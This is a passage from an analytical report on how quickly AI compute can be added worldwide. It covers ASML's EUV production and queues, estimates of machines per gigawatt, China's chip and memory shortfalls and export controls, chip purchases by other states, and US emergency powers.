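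This route adds a whole fab's worth of capacity and cuts the wait from several years to between nine and 18 months. TSMC is looking for more space of this kind. It plans to close two old fabs, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch, and use the space to support its leading-edge production.

A company can also build fab shells before it knows when it will need them. By Exyte's figures, a shell costs $4–6 billion, less than a third of the full cost of a fab, and the company can buy the tools later. The building may sit empty for years. TSMC's second Arizona building stood without tools for over a year, but because it was already there, the company could move production up from 2028 to 2027 when customers asked for more chips.

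## How fast can the supply of lithography machines grow?

ASML is trying to raise its output of EUV lithography machines by about 30% a year. It sold 48 in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 of the standard type in 2026 and 85 in 2027. A chipmaker that orders one in December 2026 will probably not get it before 2028. A gigawatt of new AI compute a year needs only a handful of these machines, so the shortage is unlikely to directly affect a state that buys its chips abroad. It matters more for states that build their own fabs, and for how much AI compute the world can add after about 2028.

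### How an EUV machine works and why only ASML makes it

An EUV machine prints a chip's circuit pattern with light. To make the light, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin, according to the energy research company Enverus. Each hit turns the tin into a hot gas that gives off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

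The light bounces off a patterned plate called a mask. More mirrors then shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine does this about a hundred times to cover one wafer. It processes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. Each wafer returns to the machine for every layer that needs EUV.

Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light that hits them. After eleven reflections only about 2% is left, so the strength of the light source largely determines how fast the machine can print.

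ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the technology in volume until about 2019. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV in the meantime. ASML also had help that a newcomer would struggle to get. Intel, TSMC and Samsung invested in the company in 2012, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. A new competitor would also have to persuade chipmakers to try an unproven machine.

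The supply of parts grows slowly because few companies can make them. Zeiss has to polish each mirror until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom, and it needs special equipment to check the result. A lack of optics has also held back shipments of ASML's older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and still print many of a chip's layers. In 2025 ASML expected weak demand for these machines and had Zeiss prepare to supply optics for far fewer. Demand recovered, but shipments in the first half of 2026 were still low, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with analysts.

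When an analyst on that call asked how soon a decision to add capacity takes effect, finance chief Roger Dassen gave the 30% a year as a guide but no lead time for any part. He said ASML's suppliers had already invested heavily in the items that take longest and were now getting the most out of those investments. Growth beyond what those investments allow would presumably need new ones and take longer.

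### How many machines ASML plans to make

ASML has raised its production plans several times in 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines, the standard type, in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to around 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and said it was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | EUV machines | Status |
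|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48, possibly including a few high-NA machines | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 low-NA | Company forecast |
| 2027 | About 85 low-NA | Company plan |
| 2028 | About 110 low-NA, perhaps more | Under study |

In July, ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the company had the capacity to meet demand, though demand was still changing. By October he expected planned supply to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, and ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). He announced no increase for 2027, so that year's shortage will probably last.

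Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the shortfall is measured against customers' forecasts, which can change before ASML delivers anything. Still, in July ASML was already preparing for 110 machines in 2028 without having orders for that many.

All of the growth through 2028 has to come from ASML's existing clean rooms. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), but Dassen told analysts in July that the campus would add capacity only after 2028.

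### The build, the queue and the installation

A few quarters ago, ASML needed about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV machine in its clean rooms, and it is trying to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. To do so, it is shortening the tests and moving prototypes and research machines out of its product assembly bays.

A shorter build time lets ASML make more machines in the same space. If each of the 65 machines made in 2026 took 22 weeks, ASML would need about 28 bays. At 15.5 weeks each, the same bays could turn out about 92 machines a year, more than the 85 planned for 2027. Reaching the 2028 figure of 110 would take about 33 bays, and ASML could get the extra five by clearing out research machines. These numbers are rough because ASML had probably begun to speed up before the end of 2026, but the 2028 figure looks feasible if parts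 suppliers can keep up.

Building machines faster does little for a customer far back in the queue. TNW reports that machines arrive more than a year after they are ordered. In July, ASML (2026) had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028, and by October some customers were asking about delivery in 2029 and 2030. A new customer in December 2026 would compete with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the other big memory makers for the remaining 2028 machines.

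Installation comes last. ASML takes each machine apart after testing and reassembles it in the customer's fab. Engineers then line it up with the other machines and print test wafers until the results are good enough for commercial chips. Four to six months is a reasonable guess for one machine in an experienced fab. That would fit within the 7 to 11 months TSMC hopes to need between the first tools and volume production at its second Arizona fab. If ASML tests its machines less before shipping, some faults may only turn up at the customer's site.

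| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing | Work starts in ASML's clean room | Shipping | About 22 weeks, falling to 15–16 | Company statement and target |
| Order to delivery | Order | Delivery | More than a year, and probably 2028 or later for an order in December 2026 | Press report and order book |
| Installation and qualification | Delivery | First production wafers | 4–6 months | Guess |

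The first two times overlap because building the machine is the last part of the wait for delivery. The times apply only if the fab is ready. In January 2026, ASML told analysts that its shipments for the year depended mainly on how quickly customers finished their new fabs, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

### How many machines a gigawatt needs

The number of EUV machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI compute depends on how many wafers the chips take, how many times each wafer goes through an EUV machine, and how many of these passes a machine completes in a year.

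The first building at Abilene has 50,000 chips on 103 megawatts, so a gigawatt of IT power would run about 485,000 chips. Each contains two dies about the size of an H100, or 970,000 in all. About 60 dies fit on a wafer, and if 80% of them work, the gigawatt needs roughly 20,000 wafers. Ordinary processors and network chips add a quarter, bringing the total to 25,000. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, which is typical of a 3-nanometer process, the logic chips need 500,000 exposures.

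Memory needs at least as many EUV exposures as the AI chips themselves. If each chip has eight stacks of 12 memory dies, a wafer yields 300 good memory dies, and each memory wafer needs four exposures, the memory takes about 155,000 wafers and 620,000 exposures. This brings the total for the chips and their memory to 1.12 million exposures.

A machine rated at 230 wafers an hour could make about 2 million exposures a year if it ran nonstop at that speed. Actual output is lower because the machine stops for maintenance and between batches, and because fine patterns need more light, which takes more time. If it averages half its rated speed, it makes about 1 million exposures a year. On these assumptions, adding a gigawatt of AI compute a year takes slightly more than one machine.

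Published estimates are higher. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a gigawatt takes 3.5 machines. The example above gets close to that figure if the chips need twice as many exposures and the machines run at a third of their rated speed. Both are plausible, because chipmakers also run test wafers, many installed machines are older and slower, and some layers need two or three exposures.

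Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) implies even more machines per gigawatt, about 4 to 6.5. It estimates that 20 extra machines a year would yield 3 to 5 million more dies of the size used in AI chips, and a gigawatt takes 970,000 dies. But the estimate spreads the machines over several customers, so some of them may be making products other than AI chips.

A third estimate of EUV machines per gigawatt comes from combining two forecasts for 2030. Enverus expects AI to use about 30% of the world's EUV exposures and chipmakers to produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year. 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, which summarizes Patel's interview, forecasts about 700 machines. Thirty percent of 700 is 210 machines, or 8.4 per gigawatt. Enverus' range of 18 to 35 gigawatts gives 6 to 12 machines per gigawatt. The two forecasts may be inconsistent, since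 Enverus could be assuming fewer machines.

So the estimates run from about one machine per gigawatt to about eight, with Patel's 3.5 in the middle. Even eight is a small share of the world's EUV machines, of which about 280 were in use in 2026, according to a rough count in Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making all the chips for a data center the size of Colossus 2 would take about 1.5% of the world's EUV machines for one year.

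Patel put the price of 3.5 machines at about $1.2 billion, against roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt they make possible, according to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Chipmakers could therefore pay far more for each machine if that got them more machines, but ASML can't build them much faster at any price. Dassen said in July that strong demand gave ASML more room to raise prices.

### Getting more wafers from each machine

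Chipmakers can also get more wafers by upgrading the machines they already have. In early 2026, ASML raised the speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. That is a gain of less than 5%, but it needs no extra floor space. Many of the upgrades are mainly software, so the machine doesn't have to stop for long. If upgrades made all 280 installed machines 5% faster, they would add as much capacity as 14 new machines, or more than two months of ASML's 2026 output.

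ASML's income from servicing and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter. Fouquet said that many of the upgrades would go to processes older than 2 nanometers, while most new machines would go to 2 nanometers and later to 1.4. Upgrading the older processes helps AI, since Nvidia and its competitors still make most of their chips on them. But as Nordqvist notes, a faster EUV machine produces more chips only if the rest of the fab can keep pace. The machines that etch, clean and test the wafers need spare capacity too.

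New machines are also getting faster, so capacity is growing more quickly than the number of machines. Dassen told analysts that ASML would ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, but that these would have about 45% more wafer capacity in total, because they would no longer include slower models. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should print 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and ASML expects it to help increase capacity around 2028. In 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it says will allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

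### What high-NA machines change

The new high-NA machines have mirrors that can focus a wider cone of light, so they can print lines about 8 nanometers across, compared with about 13 for standard machines. Numerical aperture (NA) is a measure of the cone's width, and it is 0.55 in the new machines and 0.33 in the standard ones.

A standard EUV machine can make patterns too fine for one exposure by splitting them over several masks and exposures. ASML says customers using high-NA machines have reported replacing three EUV masks with one and cutting the related process steps from about 100 to 10. On those layers, a high-NA machine could do the work of up to three standard machines if it were as fast.

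High-NA machines won't add much capacity soon, because ASML expected to sell only four or five in 2026. Even if each replaced three standard machines, they would add the equivalent of at most 15, less than a quarter of that year's output of standard machines. Intel has begun using high-NA machines to make some of its PC processors. An analyst on ASML's July call noted that TSMC has said the machines are too expensive.

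High-NA machines also suit AI processors less well than memory. A High-NA machine exposes about 430 square millimeters at a time, half as much as a standard machine. Memory dies fit within that area, but an H100 die is over 800 square millimeters, so a chipmaker would have to print each layer of it in two halves and join them precisely, or design smaller dies.

Zeiss needs completely different equipment to make high-NA mirrors, and it can't switch that equipment to standard mirrors. Giving up on high-NA would therefore do little in the short run to relieve the shortage of standard optics. For the same reason, high-NA machines mostly add to the supply, and Fouquet expects customers to consider them as a source of extra capacity once they are reliable enough.

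### Is lithography the final limit on AI compute?

Patel argues that the scarcest part of the supply chain changes over time. He says it was packaging in 2023, power and data centers in 2024 and 2025, and logic wafers and memory from 2026, and that it will be EUV machines from 2028 to 2030. Longport, in another summary of his argument, says that EUV machines may become the limit after 2028 because ASML makes fewer than 100 a year. Enverus similarly argues that companies with enough money and good planning can add power, land and cooling, but only ASML can add EUV machines.

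A chipmaker with money can get past a packaging shortage much sooner than a lithography shortage. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. ASML plans to increase its output from 48 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028, a little over twofold in three years.

But the forecast behind Patel's argument looks too low. 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) summarizes his expectation in March as about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. Four months later, ASML was studying an output of 110 for 2028. His total of 700 machines by 2030 is still about right if output reaches 110 and then stays there, since 280 plus 85 plus three years of 110 is 695. But output would probably keep growing after 2028, when a new campus would be in use.

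AI could also take a larger share of the existing machines. Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of EUV exposures in 2025. Suppose the world's EUV capacity grows by 30% a year. If AI's use doubled every year, it would need over half of all exposures in 2027 and more than the whole supply in 2029. If its use grew by 50% a year, it would need a little under half in 2030. How fast AI's use grows depends partly on chip design, because chips that provide more computing power per wafer need fewer exposures for the same compute. In either case, phone and PC makers would have to give up a lot of capacity. Enverus expects AI to grow mainly through added machines, not by taking over existing ones.

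In the near term, other limits look tighter than lithography. Enverus itself names advanced packaging as the main one. A Stanford course page on AI supply ranks energy first, citing growth of 15% a year in energy capacity and 45% in chip production. This comparison is weak because AI data centers use only a small share of the world's electricity, so they can grow much faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. AI can also take a larger share of EUV machines, but it has less room to do so because it already uses a much larger share of them.

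Memory makers need EUV machines too, so memory isn't really a separate limit. In the second quarter of 2026, they accounted for 49% of the value of all the new machines ASML sold, including older types. ASML expected its sales to them to grow by over 75% that year, compared with 25% for advanced logic. A memory maker that expands faster to relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory takes machines that TSMC might have wanted.

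A state that wants its own fab may not lose much time waiting for machines if it orders them early. A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV exposures each, needs about 7 EUV machines if they run at half their rated speed, or 11 at a third. That is 8–13% of the EUV machines ASML plans to make in 2027, a large order for a newcomer. TSMC's first Arizona fab was ready for tools 20 months after groundbreaking, so machines ordered on the day construction starts could arrive at about the right time if ASML has delivery slots left in 2028. If delivery slips to 2029, the building will be ready before the machines arrive. China can't use this route because export controls bar ASML from selling it EUV machines.

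## How do the delays differ for China and for states without advanced fabs?

China builds data centers only a little more slowly than the United States, but it can't get enough good chips to fill them. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and researchers expect its share to stay very small through 2028. States in the Gulf and Europe that have no advanced fabs can buy better chips than China can, but they have to wait for Nvidia to fill their orders, for a large supply of electricity and, in some cases, for an American export license.

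### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The best-documented Chinese AI data center is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first land clearing to 8 October 2023 and the opening of the first building to 11 June 2025, 20 months later. Abilene and New Carlisle took about 16 months. Horinger may have taken slightly less than 20 months, because the opening date is the day a satellite photographed spinning fans on the cooling towers, and the fans could have started earlier.

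| Date | Building that opens | IT power of the campus (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (est.) | 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (est.) | 6 | 351 | 141,000 |

After its first building opened, Horinger grew by 128 megawatts in 14 months, or about 9 megawatts a month, while the five largest American sites each added 40 to 75 megawatts a month. Horinger also gets only about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2. Epoch puts Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, which is consistent with what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The figure falls to 5.5% when compared with the larger total Colossus 2 reached later that year.

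The timeline shows some signs of a chip shortage, though none is conclusive. Buildings 1 and 4 looked complete or nearly complete in February 2025. Building 1 was running within four months, but Building 4 took almost 15. Building 4 was missing cooling towers, and a crane still stood over it in March 2026, so Huawei may have been waiting for equipment. But a company with thousands of chips in storage would normally hurry to finish the cooling. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of the racks are empty, based on a reported occupancy rate of 76% for the surrounding development zone.

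Building 6 would hold about 76,000 of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, if its racks are as full as those in the other buildings. That is nearly a quarter of the 950DTs that Huawei will probably make in 2026. The building would draw 60% more power than Building 5 and provide slightly less compute, because the 950DT does less arithmetic than the 910C, the best chip Huawei made in 2025. The 950DT has faster memory, which helps with inference.

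### Why chips set the pace

In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the four-year-old H100. Huawei's output therefore comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's to 23 million. All of Huawei's 2026 chips together would have about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Nvidia makes enough chips to fill in three to four weeks.

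One reason is that SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker that Huawei relies on, has no EUV machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and makes each fine pattern in several exposures, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly this level, between 7 and 5 nanometers, until the end of the decade.

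SMIC also discards a larger share of the chips it makes. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) put its yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC on the same generation of process. Defects lower yields most for large chips. At a defect density that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips working, only about 12% of dies the size of an H100's would work. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its newest chip from about 665 square millimeters each to 400.

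In 2026, however, memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that suits only part of inference. The remaining 510,000 depend on the stockpile or smuggled memory.

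SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase the number of wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. From these figures, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

The gap in computing power shrinks much less, because Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's in 2026 to about 9 times in 2028. Multiplying this ratio by the gap in memory gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, counting only the chips that Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The 2028 figure is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled the design of the chip it will mainly be selling then. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters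 more for inference, the gap in 2028 is about 32 times.

Chinese companies can put up fab buildings quickly enough. VerWey's average construction time for China was about the same as for other countries. The companies don't seem to be short of money either. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose by nearly 500% on their first day of trading in the summer of 2026, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Analysts expect CXMT to triple its memory wafer capacity by 2030. It is harder for Chinese companies to equip fabs for advanced chips and get good yields without the best foreign machines.

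### China's own lithography machines

China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, published on 29 July. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the planned output at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines would make SMIC and CXMT less dependent on imports, but they wouldn't help SMIC move beyond the kind of process it already has.

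EUV is further away. James reported in August that China had an EUV prototype that had not yet made any chips. In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90% of the source's parts were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in the same year, so the Chinese one is far too weak for a commercial fab. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine.

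Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. The experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China announced a homemade DUV machine a few years ago but that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicizing a prototype can bring in funding.

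Both professors work in a country whose chipmakers compete with China's, so they may be somewhat too skeptical. But Epoch AI also expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, and ASML took about 13 years to go from its first prototypes to volume use. China might be quicker because it knows the technology works. Still, Chinese EUV machines seem unlikely to add much to the supply of AI chips before the mid-2030s.

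### What the export controls allow

The United States and its allies control chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. ASML can't sell EUV machines to China at all. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules on other chipmaking equipment in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States also began to control high-bandwidth memory that month.

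The export controls on chipmaking machines don't cover most tools for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips directly by their copper contacts. Huawei plans to use the technique to stack processor dies, which would fit more transistors into the same area without EUV. The Dutch company Besi makes some of these tools, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

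In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming a denial, and BIS caps shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

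BIS then approved many chips for China, but few seem to have arrived. It licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records, which a House committee released on 19 November, list them as "Approved, not shipped." In July, seven months after the announcement, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

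The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, so slow officials probably aren't the whole explanation. The Chinese government may be holding back purchases. It earlier refused imports of the weaker H20, a refusal that McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The approvals are also politically awkward in Washington because the four Chinese buyers the committee highlighted are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

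If all 879,000 chips arrived, they would give China roughly as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. McGuire calculated that buying three million H200s in a year would give China more compute than it could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Importing chips could add compute faster than any change in Huawei's factories.

### Cheap power, state money and rented chips

China has much more electricity than its AI chips can use. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.9 gigawatts of IT power, or 2.2 to 2.8 gigawatts with cooling and losses, which is about 0.2% of China's average generation. McGuire counts electricity among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

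Plentiful power also makes it easier for China to use weaker chips. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of arithmetic, which is manageable in Inner Mongolia but would be a serious problem in Britain or Japan. The difference may be smaller for inference, since Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy as Nvidia's GB300 to produce the same amount of text. But power can't make up for a shortage of chips, so China's advantage will matter most if its chip supply improves.

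State direction also helps China. Beijing has put large investment funds and subsidies into chipmaking, including support for SMIC, whose low yields would otherwise make its AI chips hard to sell at a profit. It also urges Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gives Huawei customers while its software is still immature. The state has done less to concentrate the chips among a few developers, and Blablová and Rahman noted that dozens shared the supply. American cloud companies still invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones. McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies can't get the chips.

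China's most important short-term resource has been other people's data centers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the spring of 2026, estimated the compute available to Chinese companies by adding up every source it could identify:

| Source | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese brands | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
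| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total was about an eighth of the world's AI compute. A separate estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, was nearly the same, which gives the total some support. But the smuggling and rental figures are little more than informed guesses. The "Chinese brands" row also includes chips with foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

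The figure for smuggling may be too low. SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a news summary of its work, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those chips were as efficient as the ones at Colossus 2, they would equal about 1.8 million H100s, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range. Many are probably older and less efficient, so the total is likely lower, but it could still be well above 452,000.

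Chinese companies could legally rent chips overseas that they couldn't import. The distance probably matters little for large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, though ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible given the delay in sending data back and forth. In August 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, American officials began mapping how Chinese AI firms rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

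On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to close this route by requiring a license for any data center in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training. Operators who already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut them off.

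If the rule works, China could lose about a million H100-equivalents within three months. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need about 14 months to replace them. How much of this happens will depend on enforcement, since Chinese companies could hide behind intermediaries, as some smugglers already do.

### When might the gap narrow?

Researchers who study China's chip supply mostly expect the gap to stay wide for years. In December 2025, McGuire forecast that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times by late 2027. He generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Even so, he expected Huawei's total computing power to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

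Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the generous assumption and is about twice what some had expected. But Nvidia's output grew so fast that Huawei's share in 2026 is still below 4%.

Epoch AI also examined two ways Huawei might catch up. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If Chinese memory makers instead expanded much faster than analysts expect, and raised their output of high-bandwidth memory wafers 18-fold by 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is far more than 880,000, but Epoch estimates that Nvidia could already make nearly 100 million in 2028.

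Huawei is more optimistic and expects that stacking processor dies will let it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. But its first AI chip with stacked dies is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's, and stacking is much harder for a large, hot AI chip than for the phone chips Huawei is starting with.

Cunningham is more optimistic about what China can do with the chips it has. He estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is only about three to five times as good as a recent Huawei chip for inference, but eight to ten times as good for frontier training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and he calculates that the final run took about 33 days. This is progress, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

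Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips could do the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The main run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, because developers also run many experiments. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for much of a year, could support the development of such a model.

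These views conflict less than they seem to. The pessimists compare total output, which matters for mass inference and for running many research projects at once. Cunningham asks whether one Chinese developer could train one strong model, which would take only a small share of Huawei's production. The gap in total compute could therefore stay wide into the 2030s while Chinese companies keep training models not far behind the best.

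### States that buy all their chips

Most countries can't make advanced AI chips and don't plan to. For a rich state in this position, the delay is the time it takes to buy chips, get permission and connect to electricity, and these steps can partly overlap.

Buying AI chips takes a government about as long as it takes any other new customer. A buyer without an existing allocation waits behind the big American cloud companies in Nvidia's queue. A state can sometimes get chips sooner by paying early or striking a political deal.

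Permission to buy advanced chips can come quickly or take more than a year. The United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the United States in May 2025, but the rule giving its government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips didn't take effect until 14 months later, on 10 July 2026 (BIS 2026). That is almost as long as Crusoe took to open the first building at Abilene. Some sales didn't have to wait for the rule. According to McGuire, the United States planned to sell the Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025.

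Permission to buy chips can also become harder to get. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think buyers there are too likely to pass chips on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a license. The early cost may be large. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule.

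American companies that file monthly reports don't need these licenses. Microsoft could therefore keep adding chips to a data center in Malaysia while a Malaysian company waited for approval. Malaysia would have more AI chips within its borders, but Microsoft would own them, and the Malaysian government could use them only as a customer. A state that wants its own fielded capacity has to own the chips or have a contract that would remain in force during a dispute with Washington.

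European countries mostly have good access to American chips, and their main problem is electricity. A data center with a gigawatt of IT power would use about 4% of Britain's average generation and a little over 2% of France's, compared with 0.1% of China's. If a European government ordered large transformers in December 2026 and waited the average 128 weeks, they would arrive in May 2029. Even a newcomer would probably have its chips by then, so the grid connection would determine when the data center could open. A site with a working substation, such as a closed power station or steelworks, could save a year or more.

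Gulf states have plenty of gas and land and can approve a project quickly. But Gulf buyers who order large turbines for a new gas plant must wait until about 2032, as American developers do. The fastest route for a Gulf state is therefore to use spare capacity in its existing power stations, or to buy smaller turbines and engines. The opening date would then depend on the wait for chips and licenses.

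A buyer state can get far more compute per dollar than China can get from Huawei, and probably sooner. But its supply depends on the US government, which raised the Emirates' status in July 2026 and lowered Malaysia's in November. China's supply is smaller and worse, but the United States can't cut off the part that China makes entirely on its own.

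## What could a government speed up in an emergency, and what could it not?

A government can get AI compute fastest by taking over chips that are already running, which would probably take between a few days and six weeks. Building more takes far longer. Emergency powers and money can shorten the wait for permits, financing and scarce equipment, but they do little to shorten the months a wafer spends in a fab or the years a new fab needs to reach full output.

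### Legal powers to take over running chips

In the United States the main tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Title I of the act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this power is well established and defense agencies use it regularly, including for software. Under Title I the president can also make companies accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals.

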